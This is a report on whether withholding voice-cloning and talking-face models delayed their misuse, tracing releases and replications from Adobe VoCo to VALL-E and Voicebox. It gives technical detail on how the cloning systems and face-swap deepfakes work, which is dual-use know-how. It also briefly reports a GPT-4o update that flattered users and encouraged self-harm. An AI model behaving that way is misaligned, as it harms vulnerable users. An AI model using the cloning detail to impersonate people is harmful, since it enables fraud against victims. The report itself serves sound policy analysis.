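# Did withholding powerful speech and likeness models delay their misuse?

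## What withholding a model means and how its effect can be measured

Voice-cloning models imitate a particular person's speech, and talking-face models animate a particular person's photograph. Both make synthetic media, which is sound, images, video or text that software generates or alters. They have many legitimate uses, such as translating a film in the actor's own voice. Fraudsters can also use them to sound like a victim's daughter on the phone or look like a finance director on a video call. Since 2016 several developers, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, have built such models and kept all or part of them from the public because they feared this kind of misuse. Withholding means a developer's decision not to give the public a model it has built, or one function of that model. How much this helps depends heavily on what others make available in the meantime.

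### How the models copy a voice or a face

Older speech synthesizers typically learned a voice from dozens of hours of one speaker's recordings. Zero-shot voice cloning needs only a few seconds of speech and no further training on that speaker. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's VALL-E does this. A codec, a program that compresses sound, turns the sample into a grid of whole numbers. Each second has 75 columns of eight numbers, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 numbers. The model then works much like a text generator. It has learned from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, read by about 7,000 speakers, which numbers tend to follow which for a given sequence of speech sounds. The user supplies the sample and a new sentence, the model continues the grid as if the same person had kept talking,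 and the codec turns the result back into sound.

A talking-face model turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of that person speaking. In *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one network separates the person's appearance and identity, which stay fixed, from head pose and facial movement. A single code represents the lips, gaze, blinking and expression together. Another network generates head and facial movements to fit the recording. A decoder then applies these movements to the fixed appearance and identity, producing video at up to 40 frames a second, fast enough for a live call.

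The recording can also come from a voice-cloning model, so one photograph and a few seconds of speech are enough to make a complete fake. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, use the term "composition problem" for cases like this, where two pieces of research that seem harmless separately can enable serious misuse together. A developer who withholds a face model cannot control whether someone else releases a voice model.

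### What a developer can hold back

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, stress that the developer cannot recall downloaded copies and by default does not see how people use them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it released the weights for download.

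Code is the software around the weights. Some of it runs a finished model and some of it trains a new one. Withholding only the code that runs the model achieves little. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they thought were too often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a user either can't run the model at all or finds a replacement for the missing code online and has full use of it.

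The method is how a model was built and trained, and it is usually published as a paper. Wang and colleagues name the published dataset they trained on and report using 16 graphics processors. Xu and colleagues report training for roughly ten days on a workstation with four graphics processors, partly on video they had gathered themselves. A competent team that reads such a paper learns that a model like this can be built, roughly how to build it, and that the team has the resources to try. This is why Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists technical papers and training code as "components for replication", separately from access to the model itself.

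Hosted access gives an outsider none of these. The model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests and receive sound or video. Shevlane describes software as both information and a tool, and hosting lets people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer can require a login, monitor for abuse, ban offenders or withdraw a feature. It can also add a consent check, which tests whether the person being imitated has agreed. Lyrebird, an early voice-cloning company, made users speak particular phrases so that an old recording of someone else would not work.

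Hosting also lets a developer withhold one function of a model already in use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), its Voice Engine model can clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI used the model to read text aloud to ChatGPT users in preset voices while withholding custom voices from the general public.

A developer can withhold the weights, the code, the method or one function, in almost any combination, and who is kept out depends on which of these it withholds. A company that publishes the method but keeps the weights stops people who cannot train a model but barely slows those who can. In a staged release, the developer makes the same choices on a schedule, widening access step by step, for example from trusted partners to paying customers and then to everyone.

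### Four levels of replication

Replication means independently rebuilding a withheld system, but people use the word for very different achievements. It can mean writing working code, which helps only people who also have recordings to train on, processors and some skill. It can mean posting usable weights, which help anyone able to install and run a program. It can also mean offering a website or app that needs only a recording and a sentence from the user. In each case, the rebuilt model may or may not match the original's quality.

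Each level gives access to a different group of people, which is the main reason to date the levels separately. Ovadya and Whittlestone similarly argue that code, data and trained models help misusers with some technical ability, whereas ready-made software also helps people with hardly any, including those who only want some fun. The wait between levels can be long. They give the example of Face2Face, a system that changes a person's expressions in a video in real time. Three years after it appeared, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. For still pictures of invented faces, well over a year passed between the first fairly convincing results and the websites that let anyone make them with a click.

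The levels also do not arrive in a fixed order. The best-documented case is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, traces what happened next. DeepMind had a better model after seven months but did not make its weights widely available. An equally good model with downloadable weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and even then researchers had to apply for access. The time the field took to catch up with GPT-3 is therefore either seven or 23 months, depending on whether catching up requires downloadable weights. The report defines replication more strictly than most, as training an identical architecture from scratch and scoring within 2 percent of the original on the same tests. A fraudster does not need an identical architecture, so the looser levels matter more for questions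 about misuse.

Equal quality is the hardest level to date. For voices, researchers mostly use two automatic scores. Word error rate is the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the generated audio, so lower is better; speaker similarity is a measure of how close the generated voice is to the sample, so higher is better. The two can disagree. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Raon-OpenTTS*, compare open-weight models with the closed Seed-TTS and with real human recordings:

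| | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 |
| Seed-TTS (closed) | 2.25% | 0.762 |
| F5-TTS (open-weight) | 2.04% | 0.671 |
| Raon-OpenTTS-1B (open-weight) | 1.78% | 0.749 |

F5-TTS had already matched the closed model on word errors, but not on similarity, which presumably matters more to an impersonator. Raon-OpenTTS-1B comes close on similarity. Machines now beat human recordings on these scores, which probably reflects the limits of the scores more than the quality of the voices. Withholding also makes measurement harder, because outsiders cannot test a model they cannot run. Wang and colleagues therefore had to leave the similarity score blank for AudioLM, an earlier speech system.

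### The delay bought

A substitute is any other tool, open or commercial, that gives a misuser roughly the same ability as the withheld model. Suppose the developer would have released its model at time R, and the first adequate substitute became available at time S. Withholding the model then delayed misuse by at most S minus R, compared with releasing it at R. If a substitute already existed at R, the delay was zero.

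Withholding a model can delay a person's misuse by at most the time between R, when the model would have been released, and S, when a substitute becomes available. Suppose the person becomes ready to act at time T. If the model is released, the misuse begins at R or T, whichever is later. If it is withheld, the misuse begins at S or T, whichever is later. Someone who was ready before R is therefore delayed by the full interval, someone who becomes ready between R and S is delayed by part of it, and someone who becomes ready after S is not delayed at all.

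The length of the delay depends on what counts as an "adequate" substitute, as an invented example shows. A developer announces a voice cloner in month 0 and withholds it. In month 4, a rival company sells an equally good hosted service that requires an account and a payment card. In month 12, somebody posts an open-weight model of the same quality. For a fraudster who accepts a traceable account, perhaps because the card is stolen, the rival's service is an adequate substitute, so withholding caused a delay of at most four months. A fraudster who refuses to use anything that keeps records has to wait for the open-weight model, so withholding delayed that person by up to twelve months.

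The answer also depends on what kind of release the developer gave up. If the alternative was a hosted service of its own, the fraudster who avoids accounts would not have used that either:

| Longest possible delay | Developer would have posted the weights | Developer would have sold a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser who accepts a traceable account | 4 months | 4 months |
| Misuser who does not | 12 months | 0 |

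R, the date the developer would otherwise have released the model, has to be guessed. People usually use the announcement date instead, which tends to overstate the delay, since many research systems would have needed months of work before release and some would never have become products. The replication lag is the time from the announcement to a replication at a stated level. It is easy to look up, and people often quote it as if it were the delay caused by withholding. The two are equal only if the developer would have released the model on the day of the announcement, the replication was the first adequate substitute, and the misuser was ready from the start.

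The bound can also mislead because S depends on what the developer does. A release might have sped up later open models. Once weights are out, other people shrink them, adapt them and build apps on them. Rethink Priorities describes a "diffusion cascade" among language models, in which each published dataset, tool or smaller model made the next large model easier to build. Suppose that in the invented case a free, easy app follows the open model in month 18, but releasing the weights in month 0 would have led to such an app by month 3. Withholding then delayed people who need the app by fifteen months, which is longer than the twelve-month bound based on the open model's date.

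Announcing a model shortens the delay gained by withholding it, because rivals learn that the system works and that no one is selling it yet. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the builders of GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. It estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another six months would have passed before anyone else found either a model that capable or the scaling laws behind it (the regularities that predict how models improve with size), with a range of one to eighteen months. If the hypothetical rival would have needed nine months without the hint, then announcing and withholding the model delayed the rival's version by four months compared with a release, but brought it forward by five compared with silence.

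Publicity also reaches people who would misuse a model. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, and their example is the bare idea that a cloned voice could be used for phishing. They also see a case for speaking up, because without some public alarm, phone companies and online platforms may have little reason to build defenses.

### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

A delay of a given length may prevent a great deal of harm or almost none, depending on the model's marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the misuse it adds to what closed models and older technology already allow. Their analysis, written about open-weight models, has six steps. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence of what the new model adds, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states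 the assumptions. For voice fraud, the analyst would count only the harm that cloned voices add to existing phone scams. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that in 2019 a scammer in the United States could already easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number.

A model can add marginal risk even when an older tool already allows the same misuse. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others, but Kapoor and colleagues still find considerable marginal risk from open image models, because someone can tune such a model to a specific person and non-experts can then use it with little effort. They find the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws. The baseline can be either the present state of the world or a more restricted release of the same model, but they warn against assuming that a hosted version is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

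There is little good evidence on the fourth step, what a model adds. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and judged six incomplete. They found that the voice-cloning study, by Ovadya and Whittlestone, was clear about the threat and its own assumptions but made only minimal direct comparisons with closed models or other technology. Developers have since begun making such comparisons. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested gpt-oss against models already available. They gave "differential harm" more weight than in the company's earlier releases because OpenAI could do little once the weights were out. Yet according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with such baselines.

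The harm that withholding prevents is roughly the marginal risk, meaning the extra harm a release would have allowed each month, multiplied by the delay, meaning the number of months before a substitute arrived. Delaying a model for a year is therefore worth little if it is hardly better than the free ones, but even a two-month delay could be worth a lot if banks use the time to stop accepting a customer's voice as a password.

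Kapoor and colleagues do not offer this as a complete rule for deciding on releases, because it leaves out the benefits of a release and any harm that nobody has thought of yet. It can also miss risk that builds up over releases by many developers. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", meaning that access to a technology generally does not narrow once it has widened. If each developer counts only the small amount its own release adds to what is already available, the public can go from crude voice cloning to excellent free voice cloning without any single release looking risky.

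## Early withheld systems: Adobe VoCo, Google's voice cloner and face reenactment, 2016 to 2022

### Adobe VoCo and Lyrebird

In early November 2016, at its annual MAX conference, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program for editing recorded speech by editing text. Users could cut and paste words to rearrange the speech, or type a word the speaker had never said and hear it in the speaker's voice. VoCo needed about 20 minutes of that person's speech, according to The Next Web's *Adobe's upcoming audio tool lets you synthesize speech in anyone's voice* (2016).

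VoCo belonged to an older family of methods that stitch speech together from tiny pieces of real recordings. Many viewers assumed it used deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but Zeyu Jin, the Princeton doctoral student who presented it, told fxguide in *What sorcery is this?* that it did not. Jin had already published an earlier system, CUTE, which searched for pieces that matched the required sounds, came in long unbroken stretches and joined smoothly. He described VoCo as a far more sophisticated version of the same basic idea.

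Jin talked about misuse from the start. He hoped people would restrain themselves, but said that otherwise "we'll have to find a way to protect the feature and detect its use", according to ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone's mouth*. Robin Vincent, writing for the music site Gearnews, noted that Jin's team was also working on a watermark that would make edits detectable. These plans for safeguards on a product don't suggest that Adobe had decided against having the product.

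Adobe never sold VoCo, and the public record doesn't make clear why. The company called it a research project and not yet a product, according to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016). Adobe shows experiments at MAX, and only some of them later reach its software. Fear of misuse may have stopped this one. But the technique was also quickly becoming outdated, and Jin told fxguide that the future of natural speech synthesis lay in deep neural networks. These statements don't establish that Adobe withheld VoCo to prevent misuse, though people often cite it as an early case of restraint.

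A substitute appeared less than six months later. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, announced a service that would copy a voice from one minute of audio (The Next Web, *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice from just 1 minute*, 2017). Lyrebird did use neural networks. Its model first learned from many speakers, and because voices have a lot in common, it then needed little audio to learn a new one. The company demonstrated it with a fake conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said he could hear a buzz and a slight robotic sheen, and that the voices lacked breaths and lip sounds (Scientific American, *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*).

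Lyrebird also warned of fraud and stolen identities on its website, according to Biometric Update, but it presented public release as part of the answer, since people would then know that copied voices existed.

The gap of under six months is easy to overinterpret because it only measures the time between the VoCo and Lyrebird demonstrations. Lyrebird's service opened later in 2017, with a consent check. If Adobe had sold VoCo without one, it would have offered fraudsters something Lyrebird did not, but nobody outside Adobe knows whether the company would have included a check.

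### Google's three-part voice cloner

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, June 2018) described a Google system that could clone voices absent from its training data, using about five seconds of speech and no transcript. Google trained the system's three neural networks separately.

The speaker encoder turns a recording into a list of 256 numbers that characterizes the voice. It learns to do this by practicing a different task, telling speakers apart. Corentin Jemine, a student who later rebuilt the system, sets out the mathematics in *Real-time Voice Cloning* (2019). Each round of training takes ten recordings from each of 64 people and scores every recording against every person:

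similarity = w · cos(e, c) + b

Here e is the list for one recording, c is the average list for one person, and w and b are constants that the network also learns. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. Training raises a recording's score against its own speaker and lowers its score against the other 63, so recordings of one person end up with similar lists, whatever the person was saying.

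The synthesizer turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. At every step it also receives the 256 numbers from the encoder, which steer the chart toward the right voice. The vocoder then turns the chart into a sound wave. It needs no separate input about the speaker, because the chart already contains that information.

Separate training matters because the three networks need different data. The synthesizer needs clean speech with transcripts, which is scarce, and Google used public collections for it, the larger of them 436 hours of audiobooks. The encoder needs only a great many labeled speakers, and noisy recordings will do. Google had 36 million voice-search recordings from 18,000 people. Jia and colleagues measured how much this private collection helped by training other encoders on public data and asking listeners to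 rate the results from 1 to 5:

| Training data for the encoder | Speakers | Naturalness | Similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public audiobooks | 1,200 | 3.73 | 2.23 |
| Public audiobooks and celebrity videos | 8,400 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Google's voice-search recordings | 18,000 | 4.12 | 3.03 |
| Real recordings, for comparison | – | 4.42 | 4.33 |

An outsider who followed the paper faithfully but had only public data could therefore expect a similarity score of about 2.5. Even Google's own version scored well below a real recording.

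Jia and colleagues named impersonation without consent as a risk and addressed it by testing whether a speaker-recognition network could tell ten real readers from synthetic copies of their voices. The network's error rate was 2.86 percent, and they concluded that the copies were not good enough "to be confusable with a real speaker". This is reassuring about software that has reference recordings to compare with, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a frightened parent on a bad phone line would be fooled.

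Google published the paper and sound samples but no code. The paper's main text contains no promise of a release and no reason for withholding one, so safety is again only one possible explanation. Google may also have had commercial or privacy reasons, because its voice products used closely related models and the encoder was trained on its users' recordings. Other companies had similar designs anyway, and Jia and colleagues cite two from February 2018, one from Baidu and one from Facebook.

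### A student's version, one year later

Jemine was a master's student at the University of Liège in Belgium. He created his public repository on May 26, 2019, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and defended his thesis a month later. By then he had released working code, trained weights and a graphical interface meant for people unfamiliar with deep learning. These three levels of replication arrived at roughly the same time, about twelve months after Google's paper. Non-experts could operate the program, but installing it took some patience, so it fell short of an app.

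A year is a fairly short time for one student, and Jemine's thesis explains how he managed it. He wrote the encoder himself, adapted the synthesizer from code another programmer had already posted, and used an open version of a newer and faster Google design for the vocoder, which let the system generate speech in real time. Quan Wang, one of Google's co-authors, answered his questions. Because Google withheld its code, outsiders had to assemble these parts themselves, but nobody else needed to do so after Jemine had done it.

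Jemine's system was not shown to match the quality of Google's. He trained a smaller encoder on public data, for one million steps against Google's 50 million. He ran no formal listening test, which he said was beyond his means, and he had not finished the final vocoder when he submitted the thesis. An earlier prototype could clone most voices but failed on some uncommon ones, and its output contained noise. He judged the cloning "reasonably good" but weaker than methods that use more of the target's speech, and said its rhythm was sometimes unnatural. raccoonml, a programmer who later retrained the models, noted that the original weights could produce very long pauses.

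Jemine's encoder had an error rate of 4.5 percent at recognizing speakers, whereas Google had reported 10.14 percent for an encoder trained on the same public collections. Jemine was suspicious of the difference because Google's paper did not explain how the error was measured. The lower rate does not show that a student had overtaken Google. The listener ratings in Google's paper suggest that the main thing he lacked was recordings of 18,000 people's voice searches, which published code could not have supplied.

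The program spread despite its imperfect quality. By early September 2019 more than 6,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and developers had made over 700 copies to work on, according to Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* (2019). By October 2024 Ecosyste.ms counted 52,392 bookmarks and 8,767 copies. Bookmarks measure curiosity better than use, and they don't show what anyone did with the program. The first reported fraud with a cloned voice happened in the same year as the program's release. By 2024 Jemine had acknowledged in the project's introduction that it had aged, and had pointed readers to paid services and newer open models for better sound.

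### Tortoise: releasing the model, withholding the training

James Betker clearly did hold something back on ethical grounds. He built Tortoise, a voice-cloning model, at home and without his employer's involvement. He posted code for running it around the start of February 2022 and released the weights that April.

Betker built Tortoise, an open voice model, by applying the approach behind DALL-E to speech. OpenAI had described DALL-E, which generates images from text, in a paper without releasing the complete model. As Betker explains in *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023), one network takes the text and some clips of the target voice and generates many candidate sequences of sound codes. A second network ranks the candidates by how well they fit the text. A third turns the best ones into spectrograms by gradually removing noise, and a vocoder converts the spectrograms into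 sound. Publishing the method behind a withheld image model had thus helped someone build an open voice model, a route that a developer thinking only about copies of its own system would probably miss.

Betker's resources were modest. He used eight RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards in a computer worth about $15,000. He combined 896 hours of published, transcribed speech with 49,000 hours he had collected from audiobooks and podcasts, filtered for noise and transcribed automatically. The total was not far below what Microsoft used for VALL-E. He gave the training time as several months in his release notes and as one year in his paper.

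In the release notes for *TorToiSe* (2022), Betker wrote that the model worked considerably better than he had planned and that he had wondered whether the project was ethically unsound. He released it anyway, arguing that it was good at reading books but poor at most other speech, and that its imitations of public figures would not fool most people. He also supplied a detector for its output. He reasoned that if a "tinkerer" with his equipment could build such a model, any motivated company or state could too, so he preferred that everyone know what was possible.

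He also thought that a bigger model with more data would probably remove those weaknesses, so he withheld the details of how he had trained his own model. He kept his dataset private for a different reason, explaining in *DALL E for TTS* (2022) that he did not always have a license to share the recordings.

Betker later withheld one component too, the network that converts recordings into Tortoise's sound codes. Ordinary use does not require this network, but fine-tuning, or further training, on a particular person's voice does. In *Why can't TorToiSe be fine-tuned?*, a programmer known as 152334h quotes Betker describing the withholding as "my way of de-weaponizing it, to an extent". Betker added that a well-known fake podcast with Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs was made with Tortoise, which seems to conflict with his earlier claim that it could not imitate public figures convincingly.

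Betker's restraint could delay people who had enough skill and recordings to tune an existing model to one person but lacked the means to train a new one. Delaying them was worthwhile because a tuned model is more convincing. The restraint did not affect people who used the April 2022 model as released, which took only a suitable graphics card and a few short clips of a victim. They would have struggled to hold a live phone conversation, since a medium-length sentence took about two minutes on an older card, but that was a side effect of the design. Well-funded laboratories were hardly affected either, because Betker had published a description of the architecture (2022) along with the weights.

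The delay was short. Betker's paper, which gives the training details, is dated July 2022 in its manuscript and appeared publicly in May 2023. The missing component prevented people from fine-tuning Tortoise until early 2023, when 152334h explained why nobody could do it and, five days later, released code that did.

### Face reenactment and the detour through face-swapping

Face researchers also published methods without releasing their code. Justus Thies and colleagues presented Face2Face in June 2016. It made a person in an existing video take on the expressions of an actor at a webcam in real time. The system fitted an adjustable three-dimensional face model to both people, copied the actor's expression to the target and redrew the target's face, using views of the mouth from elsewhere in the target's video. The team released no official code, but in 2017 the programmer Dat Tran posted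 code for a rough imitation that used a different, simpler technique and needed separate training for each target.

In May 2019 Egor Zakharov and colleagues at Samsung's AI center in Moscow described a system that needed much less material. Their network learned how faces move from videos of thousands of people, then adapted to a new person from a handful of pictures or even one. The team used it to animate the Mona Lisa. Samsung published the paper without code, but other programmers posted unofficial versions within months.

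Usable weights for the same general ability soon came from elsewhere. Aliaksandr Siarohin and colleagues presented the First Order Motion Model in December 2019 and made both code and weights public. It takes a photograph of one person and a video of another. The model picks out corresponding points in the two and estimates how the area around each point shifts, turns and stretches. Close to a point p, it approximates the motion T of a nearby spot z as

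T(z) ≈ T(p) + J · (z − p)

where J is a small matrix that describes the turning and stretching. Mathematicians call this a first-order approximation, hence the name. The model warps the photograph accordingly and fills in whatever the movement uncovers. By April 2020 a free program called Avatarify was using it to animate faces in video calls. For someone who wanted Samsung's ability, then, the wait was a few months for code, well under a year for good weights from another team, and about eleven months for a program that worked in calls.

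By that time, people had been misusing synthetic faces on a large scale for more than two years without either system. In autumn 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The code spread over the following weeks, and in January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a desktop program for people who could not write code. Reddit banned the main forum in February, but the software was already available elsewhere.

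Face-swapping works differently from reenactment. The user collects hundreds or thousands of pictures of two people, A and B, and trains a network to compress each picture into a short code and then redraw it. The same part of the network compresses both people's pictures, so the code comes to describe things that any face has, such as expression, angle and lighting. A separate part for each person redraws the face. To make the fake video, the user compresses each frame showing A and redraws it with the part trained on B, which gives B's face with A's expression.

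Face2Face changes the facial movements of the person in a video, whereas a face-swap replaces that person's face with someone else's. Somebody making fake pornography already has a suitable video and wants another person's face on it, so Face2Face would have been of little use. A face-swap required standard machine-learning software, a well-known type of network and photographs of celebrities. Withholding reenactment code therefore did little or nothing to delay this misuse.

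Withholding could have mattered more to someone who wanted to make a politician appear to say something. Avatarify came out nearly four years after Face2Face, but withholding Face2Face probably caused a much shorter delay, because it was a laboratory prototype and far from ready for other people to use.

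## Microsoft's VALL-E and Meta's Voicebox, and the open models that caught up

In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that could imitate a new speaker's voice from a three-second recording. That June Meta described Voicebox, which made fewer mistakes than VALL-E and could run much faster. Neither company released its model, but both published detailed papers. In October 2024 a university-led team released the code and weights of F5-TTS, an open voice cloner that scored about as well as Voicebox.

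### How VALL-E works

VALL-E uses EnCodec, a codec Meta had already made public, to turn speech into codes and back. EnCodec takes in 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and produces a row of eight codes for every 320 measurements. A ten-second clip therefore becomes a table with 24,000 × 10 / 320 = 750 rows. Each code has 1,024 possible values.

The code in the first column gives a rough version of the sound at that moment, and the code in each later column corrects part of the remaining error. The early columns therefore carry broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones carry fine detail.

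Wang and colleagues split the work between two networks accordingly. Call the speech sounds of the text x, the code table of the voice sample S, and the eight columns of the new speech c₁ to c₈. The probability of a whole table is then

p(c₁, …, c₈ | x, S) = p(c₁ | x, S₁) · p(c₂ | c₁, x, S) · … · p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, S)

where S₁ is the first column of the sample. One network handles the first factor. It writes column c₁ from top to bottom, choosing each code in light of the codes above it, until it produces an end marker. It has to work in order because people speak at different speeds, so nobody knows beforehand how many rows a sentence will need. Once c₁ has fixed the length, the other network fills the remaining seven columns. It completes all the rows of a column at once, so it needs only seven passes however long the sentence is.

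Both networks receive the voice sample. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the network that generates the first column, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the other network still had it. VALL-E also tends to copy features of the sample other than the voice, such as an echo or an angry tone.

The researchers asked listeners to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the speech resembled the real speaker. They compared VALL-E with YourTTS, an earlier voice cloner whose weights were already public:

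| | Audiobook readers (40 speakers) | Speakers with varied accents (60 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS (open-weight) | 3.45 | 3.70 |
| VALL-E | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| Real recordings | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Listeners also found VALL-E slightly more natural than YourTTS, by 0.12 points in one test and 0.23 in another, on a scale from −3 to 3. Anyone could download YourTTS, so the comparison roughly measures what releasing VALL-E would have added. The gain in similarity to the target speaker was large for voices like those in VALL-E's training data and small for varied accents, although YourTTS had an advantage on the accents because it had been trained on 49 of the 60 speakers tested. The comparison left out Tortoise, which had been open since April 2022. VALL-E still slurred, skipped or repeated words, and a speech recognizer got 5.9 percent of its words wrong, against 2.2 percent for real recordings.

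The VALL-E paper disclosed nearly everything except the weights and the training code. It named LibriLight, the public collection of 60,000 hours of audiobooks, and explained how the team had transcribed it with its own speech recognizer. It also listed the size of both networks, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

It gave no reason for withholding the rest. A closing paragraph warned that people could use VALL-E to impersonate someone or fool voice identification, and suggested building a detector, but announced no decision about release. That June, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had kept the model from the public because of its potential for misuse.

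### Rebuilding VALL-E

Programmers started building their own versions within days. One known as enhuiz posted the first files of an unofficial *VALL-E* (2023) on January 11, and a day later its introduction called it a "toy" implementation. Other people could train a model with the code, but the example model had only memorized one recording. The project's notes on Ecosyste.ms call the example "not usable" and add that a properly trained model "is yet to come".

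Another programmer, lifeiteng, wrote a version that could train on a single graphics card. More than 2,100 people had bookmarked it by April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. But much like Microsoft, lifeiteng refused to provide well-trained models, to avoid abuse. Another hobbyist version, *VALL'E*, had a public online demo, and its developer was still changing it in May 2025.

Working code arrived within about a week, but people who could not train a model themselves still had to wait for someone to share a good one.

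The missing code also hindered legitimate research. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024), an academic replication done with limited resources, appeared 22 months after the original. One of its stated motives was that other researchers could not easily check VALL-E's abilities or build on its design without the original code. Meta's researchers rebuilt VALL-E for a speed test but had to leave it out of their listening tests because the model was not available.

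### Voicebox and its detector

Meta was more explicit than Microsoft about withholding its model. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) said the company was withholding the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse". Meta instead shared audio samples, a research paper and a description of a detector.

Voicebox is trained to restore a hidden part of a recording from the surrounding sound and the full transcript. To clone a voice, the user provides a short sample followed by a blank stretch, along with the words to fill it. The same method can replace a few words in the middle of a genuine recording, which VALL-E could not do smoothly because it only continued from the preceding audio.

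Voicebox fills the gap by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into speech. For each training example, take some noise n and the spectrogram s of a real recording, and mix them in proportion t, a number between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t) · n + t · s

At t = 0 this is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the real speech, so as t rises the mixture moves along a straight line from n to s. The direction of that line is s − n. The network sees only the mixture, the value of t, the transcript and the surrounding sound, and has to predict the direction. Training reduces the average of

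| v(xₜ, t, context) − (s − n) |²

where v is the network's prediction. (The formula actually used leaves a tiny amount of noise at the end.) To generate speech, the program starts from fresh noise, asks the network which way to go, takes a small step, and repeats. A vocoder turns the finished spectrogram into sound.

Voicebox generates speech in steps, and more steps give a more accurate result but take longer. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model's fastest setting produced ten seconds of speech in about 0.31 seconds, roughly 20 times faster than VALL-E. With 64 evaluations of the network, the model was slightly slower than VALL-E.

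Voicebox's word error rate was 1.9 percent, against VALL-E's 5.9 percent. Its speaker similarity was 0.681, against 0.580, when measured against a version of the sample processed by the model's own sound converter. Against the original sample, the fairer test between different models, Voicebox scored 0.662. Listeners could still hear a difference from real speech, rating Voicebox 3.71 out of 5 for similarity and real recordings 4.01. Le and colleagues also cautioned that the model had learned from people reading aloud and might do worse at casual conversation, with its laughs and "um-hmms".

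The detector was weaker than Meta's announcement suggested. Meta called it "highly effective", and it did separate original recordings from Voicebox's output without a single error. But Le and colleagues found that a detector could just as easily separate original recordings from the same recordings after a vocoder had processed them. Most likely, then, it was recognizing traces of the vocoder and not of the fake speech. They therefore also tested it on real speech that had gone through the vocoder:

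| Share of the recording that Voicebox generated | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 80.9% |
| 30% | 70.4% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The detector did worst on mostly genuine recordings with some words replaced, probably because it averaged its predictions over the whole clip. Such edits could be very useful to someone who wanted to alter a recording of a politician. The team tested the detector only on Voicebox, so it is unclear how well it would work on other voice cloners.

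### VALL-E 2 and E2 TTS

In June 2024 Microsoft researchers described two more voice cloners within weeks of each other, and withheld both.

*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the original design and fixed its unreliable speech. The old model chose each audio code at random, according to its calculated probabilities, so over hundreds of choices it occasionally picked a bad one. Restricting it to the most likely codes prevented this but could make it produce endless silence. VALL-E 2 combines the two methods. It normally chooses among the most likely codes, but if the chosen code already appears more than once in the last ten, it draws again from the full range. It can also write several codes at once, which shortens the sequence.

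Microsoft's researchers reported "human parity" for VALL-E 2, which they defined as scoring better than real recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They claimed it only for two collections of read speech, and the result is weaker than it sounds. In the audiobook test, listeners rated VALL-E 2 at 4.61 for similarity and the real recordings at 4.13, but the original VALL-E also beat the real recordings, at 4.45. Eskimez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *E2 TTS*, saw the same pattern in their own test. They suggested that a real clip can sound less like the sample than a clone does because some audiobook readers use different voices for different characters. On the automatic similarity score, VALL-E 2 did worse than the real recordings, with 0.643 against 0.779.

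E2 TTS, the other Microsoft system, was a simplified Voicebox. Voicebox needs a program that finds when each speech sound occurs in the training recordings, and a separate network that predicts how long each sound should last in a new sentence. E2 TTS is trained without either. It takes ordinary letters and adds filler symbols until the text is as long as the spectrogram, so a 50-character sentence with a 500-step spectrogram gets 450 fillers. The network has to learn which letters belong to which moment. This takes more training, but it worked better. Listeners rated the naturalness of the best version 0.05 points below real speech, and that of Voicebox 0.78 points below.

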